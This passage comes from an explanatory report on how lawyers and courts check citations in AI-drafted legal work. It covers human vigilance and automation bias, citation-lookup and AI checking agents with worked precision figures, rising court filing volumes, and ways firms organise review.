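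None of the studies described here tested whether people forget time spent on scattered checking. METR measured how wrong the developers were but not why. One other possible reason is that work seems shorter when it is more pleasant, and the students in the GPT-4 trial said they got more satisfaction from their work when they could use the model. A law firm could test whether lawyers forget checking time by asking them how long they spent checking a memo and comparing their answers with the research database's record of when they opened each decision.

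## How checking gets worse as volume grows

A lawyer who finishes each memo faster will probably write more of them, and someone has to check them all. The number of wrong citations that get past the checker depends on three things:

errors missed = citations checked × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that the checker misses

In a hypothetical example, a lawyer checks 200 citations a month, 5% of which are wrong, and catches 90% of the errors. The firm then switches to a model that gets only 2.5% of citations wrong, but the lawyer now has 600 to check each month and catches only 70% of the errors.

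| | Old model | New model | New model, if detection stayed at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations checked | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Share wrong | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Wrong citations | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong citations missed | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Missed per 1,000 citations | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The new model is twice as accurate, but the lawyer misses 4.5 wrong citations a month instead of one. Most of the increase comes from the lower detection rate. If the lawyer still caught 90% of the wrong citations, the monthly total would rise only to 1.5, and each citation would be more reliable than before. Because the lawyer now catches only 70%, each citation is less reliable than it was with the worse model. The lawyer would have to catch 80% of the wrong citations to keep citations as reliable as before, and 93% to keep the monthly total at one.

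Lawyers could catch a smaller share of errors simply because they have less time for each citation. At the 19 minutes assumed in the memo example, checking 200 citations takes 63 hours and checking 600 takes 190, more than most people work in a month. A lawyer who still has only 63 hours can spend about six minutes on each citation, which is too short to read most decisions. Software companies have a similar problem. According to MIT Sloan, AI now writes more code than anyone can realistically audit, and companies often release it anyway.

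Researchers have also described four other reasons why checkers miss errors, which could affect even a lawyer with plenty of time.

### Attention falls with time on task

People who watch for a rare signal get worse at noticing it the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, observers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and had to press a key whenever it took a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to rare faults, describes the decline in human observers as well documented and adds that it grows as the signal becomes rarer.

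Legal checking differs from the clock test because a false quotation stays on the page, while a double step of the clock hand is over in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for radiology, where an image remains on the screen until the reader moves on. A lawyer whose attention wanders can reread the passage, so tiredness probably does more harm by making the lawyer decide not to reread than by causing the lapse in attention.

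The clock test also suggests that session length matters more than the monthly total. Most of the loss came early, so checking 600 citations in short sessions might cause less trouble than checking 200 in a few long ones. Higher volume would reduce vigilance mainly by making sessions longer.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in a short session. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first tested this prevalence effect in the laboratory by asking people to search cluttered displays for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

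According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also need more evidence before they report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms. A lawyer who has just checked fifty good citations might similarly skim the next decision, or assume that a slight mismatch in a quotation is a typing error.

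Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners, and calls it particularly stubborn. Telling people how rare the targets are doesn't remove it either. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. One group knew that 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, and missed 51.1% of those images on average over twelve blocks of 80.

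Combining the answers of seven students by majority vote slightly raised the miss rate. If each person misses more than half of the targets, the majority will usually miss them too. Law offices don't vote on citations, and one colleague's doubt is enough reason to open a case, so a second reader could still help. But readers who all expect the memo to be correct may miss the same errors.

Errors in AI citations are more common than the targets in cancer screening or airport baggage checks, whose prevalence *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts at well below 1%. But Liu and colleagues found error rates of 1% to 7% for later ChatGPT models, and laboratory searchers do badly when targets are that rare. Still, halving the error rate from 5% to 2.5% probably wouldn't by itself lower detection from 90% to 70%, because it is a much smaller change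 than going from 50% to 1%.

The effect should also depend on the kind of check. A database search for an invented case finds nothing, however rare invented cases are, so their rarity can do harm only if it leads the lawyer to skip the search. Checking whether a long decision supports a sentence is more like reading an X-ray, because the lawyer can look straight at the problem and miss it.

### Trust in a tool that is usually right

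Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for contrary evidence. Complacency, which is closely related, is watching a system less carefully because it has been reliable. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that both affect experts as well as beginners, and that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. A lawyer with several open cases usually has such competing tasks.

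People sometimes notice their own checking getting worse. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

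The rarity of errors can't explain this result, because 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the experiment were wrong. The radiologists were also judging images in their own field, whereas a lawyer may use AI because a subject is unfamiliar. However, the AI product was simulated, and a rating takes less effort to accept than a page of legal argument, so the size of the drop may not carry over to legal research.

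*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a simulated diagnosis study with 223 healthcare professionals, who did worse with wrong AI advice than with none. It adds that people defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to check. If that applies to law, lawyers will be most inclined to trust the model about what a case decided, because that takes the longest to check. If Fan and colleagues' results carry over to memos, most of the errors that remain once a tool can search for real cases are also about what a case decided.

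### Not knowing when to stop

Someone writing a memo usually knows when it is finished, but someone checking one can always compare another passage or run another search. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, writes in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026) that the checker doesn't know whether the memo contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. She adds that checking is discouraging because an hour of it may find nothing wrong, and any error it does find has to be corrected and rechecked. She calls all of this the verification burden, and cites a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems.

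Her argument doesn't include an experiment on when checkers stop. The nearest evidence is that people end a search sooner when targets are rare. Stopping early isn't necessarily careless, because most of the time there is nothing left to find.

*Counting the Bandages* works out how long a sensible person should keep checking. It assumes that the chance of finding an error grows with time spent, but more and more slowly:

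chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here V is the number of minutes spent checking, and κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. The checker should stop when another minute of checking costs more than it is likely to save. This gives

V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

In this formula, q is the share of drafts that contain an error, c is the number of minutes lost by missing an error, and R is the number of minutes needed to repair one. If q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time.

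Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. Then q† is 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the lawyer should spend about 12 minutes checking each draft. If a better model lowers that share to 2%, four minutes is enough. In both cases, 0.85% of all drafts go out with an undetected error, so the better model saves checking time but doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out with errors. A lawyer who handles three times as many drafts will therefore miss three times as many errors, even without being tired, bored or careless.

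The lawyer should check for longer when the stakes are higher. If a missed error wasted a hundred hours, q† would fall to about 0.08%. The formula also requires the lawyer to know how often the model fails. Someone who believes that 1% of drafts contain an error when 10% do will check for less than a minute instead of 12, and let ten times as many errors through. By the paper's calculation, this saves about 12 minutes per draft at first but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted.

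The paper tested part of this on an AI reviewer rather than on people. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low instead of the correct one, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none at the correct rate.

### People reviewing the work of language models

In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). If lawyers caught a similar share, say 30%, the lawyer in the example would miss seven wrong citations a month with the old model and between ten and eleven with the new one, even though the detection rate had not fallen.

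The doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But the review *For the record*, which covers software that writes up medical appointments, suggests omissions may be especially hard to spot. A doctor may know what a short message to a patient should contain, but a lawyer often has to run a new search to find out which cases a memo should cite.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how people checked computer code over several tasks in a row. Thirty-six people who knew the programming language Python asked an AI agent to write six small programs. Two were correct, and two had faults that an automatic test exposed. The other two had silent faults, meaning that they passed the test but each broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

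Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The passed test seems to have reassured them, much as finding a case in a database might reassure a lawyer who then doesn't read it.

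Participants may have been more alert only briefly after a visible failure. They caught 12 of the 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. If so, lawyers with better models would be less alert when an error appears, because they will see long runs of correct citations between errors. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and participants as a whole did no better after seeing a visible failure than before.

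The experiment doesn't show fatigue. Participants caught 28% of the silent faults in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first programs performed. Six tasks are also too few to show what happens over a working day. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. For lawyers, this suggests that knowing the area of law may help more than knowing the tool.

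Other reviewers have done much better. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a language model's responses. It concludes that cardiologists who oversee the model identify most hallucinations. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out errors they didn't notice.

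These good results come from settings where errors were very common or the reviewers were working in their own field. A lawyer who uses AI to research an unfamiliar subject has neither advantage. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) describes the design, but not yet the results, of an experiment that would come closer to legal research. Participants review literature that contains fabricated citations, some under time pressure, while the software records what they check.

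### The nearest evidence from law

No study appears to have measured what share of AI errors lawyers catch, or how that share changes over a working day. Williams notes that existing studies of legal AI don't measure how easy its errors are to detect. Any figure for this share, including the 90% and 70% in the example, is therefore a guess.

The closest legal research is about document review. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents the other side properly requests, and teams of lawyers may read many thousands of emails to find them. Herbert Roitblat and colleagues had two teams review the same 5,000 documents for a 2010 study. Of the documents at least one team marked as relevant, both teams marked only 28%.

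Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared human review with software-assisted review in 2011, using emails from the energy company Enron. On average, the human reviewers found about 59% of the relevant documents, and only 32% of the documents they marked were relevant. With software, the figures were 77% and 85%.

Some of this disagreement must come from the task, because people can reasonably differ about whether an email is relevant. The results therefore apply more to judging whether a case supports a proposition than to checking whether the case exists, which isn't a matter of judgment. However, the lawyers in Verma's small test agreed with one another much more often than these reviewers did. The two studies also didn't measure reviewers hour by hour, so they show that large-scale human review is unreliable but not that it gets worse during the day.

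Williams also notes that document review deals with a fixed collection, so someone can take a sample and estimate how many relevant documents the reviewers missed. Memos are not samples from a fixed collection, so a firm that handles many of them learns little about the next memo from finding no errors in earlier ones.

### Why there is more to check

Newer models cite more cases per document, so lawyers have more to check even if they write no more documents than before. They will probably write more as well. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, bases this prediction on an observation the economist William Stanley Jevons made in 1865, that more efficient steam engines had increased England's use of coal. Each unit of power took less coal, so steam power became worth using for many more purposes.

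Chang expects cheaper legal work to have a similar effect. People who could not afford a lawyer may hire one, and a business that used to send only its most valuable contracts for review may send all of them. Clients and courts may also come to expect more thorough work. Chang writes that when Lexis introduced computerised research in 1973, lawyers did more research instead of billing fewer hours. Word processors made legal documents longer. By 1998, the committee responsible for the federal appeal rules considered the old fifty-page limit on briefs "virtually meaningless", because computers let lawyers fit much more text on a page.

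The comparison with coal doesn't prove that total legal work will grow. Chang's sources on energy put the usual rebound at 20% to 40% of the saving, plus another 20% to 30% for oil from wider price effects, and one concludes that a rebound above 100% may be rare. But checking can increase even with a smaller rebound. If AI halves drafting time and lawyers use 60% of the time saved to write more memos, a firm that used to write 100 memos in 100 days would write 160 in 80 days. It would spend a fifth less time drafting but have 60% more memos to check.

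Some of the growth may be deliberate. AI as Normal Technology points out that digital documents could have made litigation cheaper, but litigators used the volume of documents to raise their opponents' costs. Litigators could use AI to do the same with motions and briefs.

Federal court records already show more activity. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases. People without lawyers brought 16.8% of cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a historical level of about 11%. The study also counts docket entries, which include filings, orders and hearings, in the first 180 days of each case. By the second quarter of 2025, the average had risen 38% in cases brought without a lawyer, from 16.9 to 23.3, and 23% in cases with lawyers on both sides, from 18.2 to 22.5, so people without lawyers are not the only source of growth.

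The number of docket entries is only a rough measure of the amount of checking, because a three-page motion counts the same as a fifty-page one and some entries are the court's own orders. Shah and Levy also can't prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to the models at about the same time, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

They also ran the test of 1,600 federal complaints that Williams cites, using 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. The detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged then roughly tripled each year, from 1.0% in 2023 to 10.5% in 2025, and reached 18.0% in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. False alarms are unlikely to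 explain the rise, because the detector flagged almost none of the older complaints. If it missed some AI text, the true share is higher.

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* gives a stronger reason to doubt the exact percentage. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The researchers then calibrated detectors with filings from Charlotin's database, which were already known to involve AI because they cited invented cases. They found signs of AI in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026, up from almost none in 2022. AI use has clearly grown, but estimates of how much depend heavily on how researchers measure it.

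A person who files an AI-written complaint might also have sued without AI, so the complaint may not add to the number of cases. State courts received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, up from 11.3 million in 2022, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Court researchers in the article did not know whether AI caused the increase. The timing suggests that AI caused at most a small part of it, since Shah and Levy's detector flagged only 1% of federal complaints in 2023, and their docket counts did not rise noticeably until 2025.

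There is less evidence on volume inside law firms. Martin describes a study in which Berkeley researchers followed a 200-person technology company for eight months. Employees using AI worked faster, took over colleagues' tasks and worked into the evening, although nobody had asked them to. Martin expects lawyers to do the same, with sole practitioners taking on cases outside their field. Volume would rise, and these lawyers would catch fewer errors because they would know less about the law they were checking.

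Deadlines and billing could add to the pressure. Court deadlines stay the same when a lawyer has three times as many citations to check, and lawyers in several sanctions cases have blamed a lack of time. An annual target for billable hours doesn't necessarily discourage checking, because lawyers can bill for it. A fixed fee gives them more reason to hurry, since the firm earns the same amount whether it checks a memo for one hour or six. Nobody seems to have measured whether deadlines or billing affect how many errors lawyers miss.

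### Who checks when the filer does not

*AI Debt*, a preprint by Liu and colleagues, compares unchecked AI output to a loan that someone other than the borrower often has to repay. In court, the checking falls to the opposing lawyer, the law clerk and the judge, and the preprint cites several decisions in which courts have called them badly placed to do it. They didn't choose the citations and may not know how the filer found them, so they have to check them from scratch.

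Leaving citations unchecked can also multiply the work. At 19 minutes per citation, a lawyer who files a brief with twenty unchecked citations saves 6.3 hours. If the opposing lawyer and the law clerk each check all twenty, they spend a total of 12.7 hours. Some of that time isn't extra, because both would read the important cases even if the brief had been carefully checked. But the opposing client pays for part of it, and an opponent without a lawyer may not have access to the databases needed to check the citations.

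Judges have little time to check citations. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that speakers at a Stanford conference described judges who handle more than 100 cases on some mornings. In a four-hour morning, that is less than two and a half minutes per case, about as long as Sager's court staff needed to look up one citation by hand. Many of those cases probably involve no briefs, but a judge would not have time to check the citations in the ones that do.

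By the second quarter of 2025, cases brought without a lawyer were producing 158% more docket entries per federal court than their earlier average. Shah and Levy found that these cases still take about as long to finish as before. Since only Congress can add permanent federal judgeships, courts must be working harder, spending less time on each filing, or both, but the data can't show which. If they are spending less time, more errors could pass from briefs into decisions that later lawyers will cite. Stanford HAI notes that fake citations have already appeared in documents from prosecutors and judges.

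## Tools that help a person check

Some tools check whether a citation exists, some use a model to assess whether a source supports a claim, and some show the reader the relevant passage. They save time only if the lawyer can safely do less checking afterwards. A tool that raises many false alarms adds work, and one that finds no problems may lead the lawyer to read less carefully.

### Looking up citations

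The simplest tools compare each citation with a collection of real ones. Free Law Project's Citation Lookup takes one citation at a time, but the organisation also offers developers an interface that checks every citation in a brief at once. Hicks says the interface compares them with more than 18 million citations in CourtListener and flags any it can't find. A firm could build this into its document software so that nobody has to remember to run it.

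A look-up like this reduces work, but it also raises some false alarms. CourtListener could not find about 10% of the real citations in the old appeal briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. At that rate, a memo with twenty real citations would have about two false alarms, which a lawyer with a Westlaw or Lexis subscription can usually clear in a few minutes.

AI agents that run the look-up themselves differ in how they treat a citation they can't find. Liu and colleagues tested several agents on excerpts containing 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, flagged 10.9% when running the Opus 4.8 model. The better agents kept looking after CourtListener returned no match. For *Walters v. Benedict College*, a trial court decision with only a Westlaw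 number, GPT-5 searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the same case and number. Such a match is good evidence if the document is old but weaker if it is new, because fake citations have begun to appear in judges' own decisions. Claude Code often searched for the opinion's content instead, which can show that the case is real but not that its Westlaw number is right.

Commercial citators raise false alarms too, like the harmless yellow flag on *Mata*.

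A clean result from both tools does not show whether the memo uses the case correctly. Hicks writes that catching a misstated case still takes careful reading, and that catching a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client.

### An agent that checks whole excerpts

Liu and colleagues built a test called LePhantomCite to measure how well AI agents find all five types of citation error. It has 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are wrong. A thousand of the excerpts come from the old appeal briefs, and the researchers inserted errors into half of those. Language models wrote the other 300, which state what a case decided. The researchers checked these against Westlaw and found only 42 free of errors.

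The agent first lists the citations, quotations and stated holdings in an excerpt. It then takes up to 30 steps, such as looking up a citation, searching the web, opening an opinion or searching its text. After each step it updates a record of what is correct, wrong or still undecided. At the end it returns the pieces of text it has marked as wrong.

The scores count these pieces of text, not whole citations or excerpts. A flagged piece is a hit if it contains the wrong text or is contained in it. Recall is the share of wrong pieces that the agent flags, and precision is the share of flagged pieces that really are wrong. F1 combines the two:

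F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. An agent that flagged everything would have perfect recall, but if only a quarter of its flags were right, its F1 would be 40%.

On the 390 excerpts set aside for testing, GPT-5 reached a recall of 84.4% and an F1 of 55.0%. Rearranging the formula gives its precision:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) = 0.41

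This agrees with the 40.8% precision that the researchers report, which means that about three in five of GPT-5's flags were false alarms. Without the search tools, its recall was only 58.2%, and its precision was also slightly lower.

Claude Code with Opus 4.8 had the highest F1 score, 68.8%. Its precision, 76.1%, was much higher than GPT-5's, but its recall, 62.8%, was lower. The two agents also differed in which errors they found.

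| Type of error | Share found by GPT-5 | Share found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference do not match | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5's perfect score on nonexistent cases probably overstates its ability to detect them, because the researchers invented the citations using reporters that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". The fake citations that chatbots produce often name a real reporter, so they are harder to spot. Pincite scores were low partly because many free copies of opinions have no page numbers.

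The agents also had an easier job than a lawyer with a full brief. The median excerpt contained two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000. GPT-5 still used up its 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, often by repeating searches. Even so, the agent found over ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, so it could be useful as a second check.

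### False alarms when errors are rare

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are wrong, far more than in most memos. When errors are rarer, an agent has fewer real errors to find and more correct citations that it could flag by mistake. The effect is easy to estimate if each flagged piece of text counts as one citation, though this is a simplification because a reference, a quotation and a holding can all belong to the same citation.

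At the test's error rate, 246 of every 1,000 citations are wrong, and GPT-5 would flag 208 of them. If those are 40.8% of all its flags, it would also flag about 301 of the 754 correct citations, or 40%. If only 5% of the 1,000 citations were wrong, GPT-5 would, at the same rates, flag 42 of the 50 wrong ones and 380 of the 950 correct ones.

| Per 1,000 citations, 50 of them wrong | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
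|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations flagged | 42 | 31 |
| Wrong citations missed | 8 | 19 |
| Correct citations flagged | 380 | 61 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 10% | 34% |

GPT-5's precision falls from 41% to 10%, although the agent has not changed. A lawyer would have to look at nine false alarms for every real error it flags. Claude Code raises far fewer false alarms but misses more than twice as many errors as GPT-5.

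Whether either agent saves time depends on whether the lawyer still checks the citations it doesn't flag. At 19 minutes each, checking all 1,000 would take 317 hours. Checking only the flagged ones would take 134 hours with GPT-5 and 29 with Claude Code. But a careful lawyer who checks everything and catches 90% of the errors misses five, and would miss at least eight by checking only GPT-5's flags or at least 19 by checking only Claude Code's. A tired lawyer who checks everything but catches only 70% misses 15, so GPT-5 could help that lawyer, but relying on Claude Code would still mean missing slightly more errors.

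These figures assume that the lawyer recognises every real error among the flags. That is optimistic, because a lawyer who has just dismissed nine false alarms may also dismiss a tenth flag that marks a real error.

If the lawyer reads everything anyway, the flags save no reading time but may catch errors that the lawyer would have missed. However, the lawyer could become more likely to miss errors in the citations that aren't flagged, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. About 1.3% of the citations that GPT-5 doesn't flag would be wrong, as would 2.0% of those that Claude Code doesn't flag. Many of these errors would be wrong page numbers and misdescribed holdings, which a quick look doesn't reveal.

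### Comparing a claim with its source

Checking a citation is easier for a model if it already has the right court opinion. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court, each paired with a one-line description like those lawyers put in brackets after a citation. The models had to classify each description as supported by the decision, contradicted by it or not addressed in it.

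Demir and Canbaz used a language model to write the 3,396 descriptions, including the false ones. Some of the false descriptions reversed the outcome of the case, and others attributed the majority's view to a dissent or added a plausible detail that the decision never mentions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 97% correct. The same model had also selected the descriptions from real briefs that served as examples for the test, which may have given it an advantage.

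Taken together, the seven models wrongly rejected 2.2% of the supported descriptions. They accepted 4.3% of the contradicted ones and 15.4% of those the decision did not address. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 citations are wrong, here because the case doesn't address the point. A model with these error rates would catch 42 of them and raise 21 false alarms, compared with GPT-5's 380. The two tests differ in many ways, but this suggests that many of the agent's false alarms come from finding and matching sources, not from reading them. A tool that opens the right opinion first might therefore raise far fewer false alarms.

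The models' worst weakness was accepting claims that sound right. Several accepted a description of one case as an appeal about "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", although the decision gives only the number of the traffic law. The description accurately describes that law, so this error would probably do no harm. But the same weakness could lead a model to accept a correct rule cited to a case that never states it.

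A model given only one opinion may correctly determine whether the opinion supports a claim, but not other things, such as whether the opinion binds the court where the lawyer is filing.

### Asking a second model

The seven models often made different mistakes. Demir and Canbaz found 290 descriptions that at least three models got wrong, but only eight that all seven got wrong. This is a good reason to compare two models' answers and have a person check any disagreements.

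Demir tested that idea in October 2026 in *Commit or Abstain?*, using 5,314 passages from court opinions. Each passage cites a case, but the description of what that case decided is missing. A model has to pick the right description from five candidates or answer that none of them fits. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none". Six ordinary language models still picked a description in 38% to 86% of those passages.

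The best of the six, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, picked a wrong description for 18.4% of all passages. Demir then accepted its answer only if a second model, from Perplexity, gave the same one. The second model is a decision model, a type introduced in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It added only about 1% to the cost. Wrong picks fell by about half, to 9.4%, while correct picks fell only from 78.5% to 78.0%.

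Combining the two models made more work for people than using Gemini alone. The share of passages sent to a person even though the right description was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. People also have to review passages for which none of the candidate descriptions was right, and the paper counts sending those to a person as a correct answer. A lawyer can't tell the two kinds of passage apart without reviewing both. Together they make up just over a fifth of all passages with Gemini alone, and at least a third with the two models combined.

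Agreement between the models is also not a good reason to skip reading the case. Roughly 15% of the descriptions that both models picked were wrong, compared with 24% of those that Gemini picked alone. The rate would probably be lower in practice, because the right answer was deliberately left out of almost a third of the passages. But a lawyer checking a memo doesn't have a list of five candidates to choose from, so the figures may not apply directly to that work.

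A firm that considers a wrong citation ten times as bad as an unnecessary review could make the check stricter. For most pairs of models, the best setting would then send more than half of the passages to a person, and wrong picks would fall to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is, and leaves the choice to the lawyer or firm.

### Pointing the reader to the passage

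A tool can show the reader where to look instead of judging the text. *Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021) tested this at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The company's editors, who are trained lawyers, publish short summaries of the allegations in new lawsuits. A model drafts each summary, and an editor checks it against a court document of 10 to 100 pages.

The researchers shaded the words in the document according to how much weight the model had given them when writing the summary. Two experienced editors each checked 11 summaries with this shading and 11 without it. Their median time was 83 seconds with the shading and 148 seconds without it. Highlighting the sentences whose wording most resembled the summary saved almost no time. The editors preferred the shading partly because it also helped them find details to add.

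The result is fragile because the study had only two editors. Without highlighting, one editor's median time per summary fell from 132 seconds in the first round to 72 seconds in the second, three weeks later. That drop is about as large as the one credited to the highlighting, though the cases were different and the editor had had more practice with the test software. The study also didn't measure how many errors the editors caught.

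The editors' comments are the best available evidence of how a clean result affects legal reviewers. One said, "I saw all light blue, saw no injuries - I felt confident". This editor took the pale shading to mean that the document contained no injuries the summary should have mentioned. The model processed only the first 4,800 words of a document, and the software left the rest unshaded, but the shading gave the editors the impression that the model had covered the whole case. An injury mentioned near the end of a long document would therefore have looked unimportant.

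Nielsen and colleagues used the same shading in an experiment with 206 law students from nine American schools. The students read three complaints and answered questions about the facts and the legal claims. The researchers randomly assigned each student the shading, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Students without AI took about 22 minutes on average, and those with only the shading took about 16, or 30% less. The summary alone did not change the time, and students who had both were slower than those with only the shading. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the questions correctly.

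This is much stronger evidence of a time saving than the test with two editors. It isn't evidence about catching errors, because the researchers used only the 58 complaints, out of an initial 100, for which two lawyers had judged the AI summary ready to publish. The students were also looking for facts in a document, not checking someone else's account of it.

It isn't clear why the shading helped. Students who had it did no better on questions whose answers were shaded. *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023), a parallel study with the same students, found that the shading didn't change the share of time they spent on each part of a document. So they don't seem to have saved time by skipping the pale parts, which is reassuring, although a misleading display might have a different effect.

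Thomson Reuters had a stake in both experiments. All five of the first paper's authors worked there, as did two of the second paper's four. One of those two, Norkute, worked on both papers. For the second, the company supplied the model, ETH Zurich paid for the experiment, and a contract guaranteed the researchers' freedom to publish.

In a research memo, a similar display could open each cited decision at the passage the memo relies on. A lawyer would find the passage faster but might then read nothing else. In the *Mata* example, the display would open the decision at page 448, and the lawyer would still have to read on to reach the finding of bad faith.

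A display can also show what is missing. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, describe a prototype for checking summaries of witness testimony. A model lists the facts in the transcript, and the screen shows which facts the summary leaves out and which of its citations are too weak. In one example, a summary says that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The prototype marks the citation as insufficient because the cited lines give the amount but don't mention life insurance. The prototype can list missing facts because everything relevant is in one transcript. A research memo has no such fixed source, so a tool would first have to search for the cases the memo should have cited. The paper reports no test with users, so it doesn't show whether the warnings save time or how many are false.

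## Organising review so that errors are caught

Checking can use up the time AI saves, so whoever runs review in a law firm, legal aid office or court first has to decide which work to give the model. Williams lists five choices for a lawyer when checking takes a lot of time, but says only that a lawyer's duties permit all five and that some may still leave the lawyer liable. The reasons in the table are therefore judgements rather than rules.

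| Choice | When it is defensible | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the task | Nobody in the office knows the field well enough to judge the answer | The client may find no other help |
| Do it without the tool | Checking would take longer than research by hand, or a specialist already knows the cases | Research by hand also produces errors |
| Use the tool only on parts that someone can check | Most research tasks | The office may be wrong about how well the tool does those parts |
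| Check everything | Anything that goes to a court | Checking may use up all the time saved |
| Check part and accept the remaining risk | Early internal work that someone will check again before anyone relies on it | A later reader may assume that someone has checked it all |

Declining is hardest to defend in legal aid. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little help with 92% of their civil legal problems. A legal aid office might do better to give the model a narrower job, such as listing possible cases, and have a lawyer read them and write the memo.

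Partial checking suits a memo on whether a claim is worth pursuing, as long as the author marks every citation that nobody has read, but it doesn't suit a brief. Even an office that tries to check everything accepts some risk, because reviewers overlook errors and don't always find every relevant case when they search.

### Procedure in place of evidence

To choose well, an office would need to know how often its tool fails at each task. Williams read the rules, bar association reports, ethics guidance and training materials on AI in New York's courts and found repeated requests for error rates that nobody has measured. One training course tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate". A guide for legal aid programmes tells them to track error rates themselves. The state bar association has acknowledged that no independent benchmarks are available.

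Williams argues that institutions fill this gap with procedures such as training, written policies, approved tools and compulsory review. These procedures leave records that an auditor can inspect, but the records don't show whether anyone caught the errors. For instance, when New York's court system approves a tool for its staff, it confirms that the tool is technologically safe but doesn't vouch for its performance on any particular task. Likewise, a signature under the model rule in Part 161 certifies only that a review took place.

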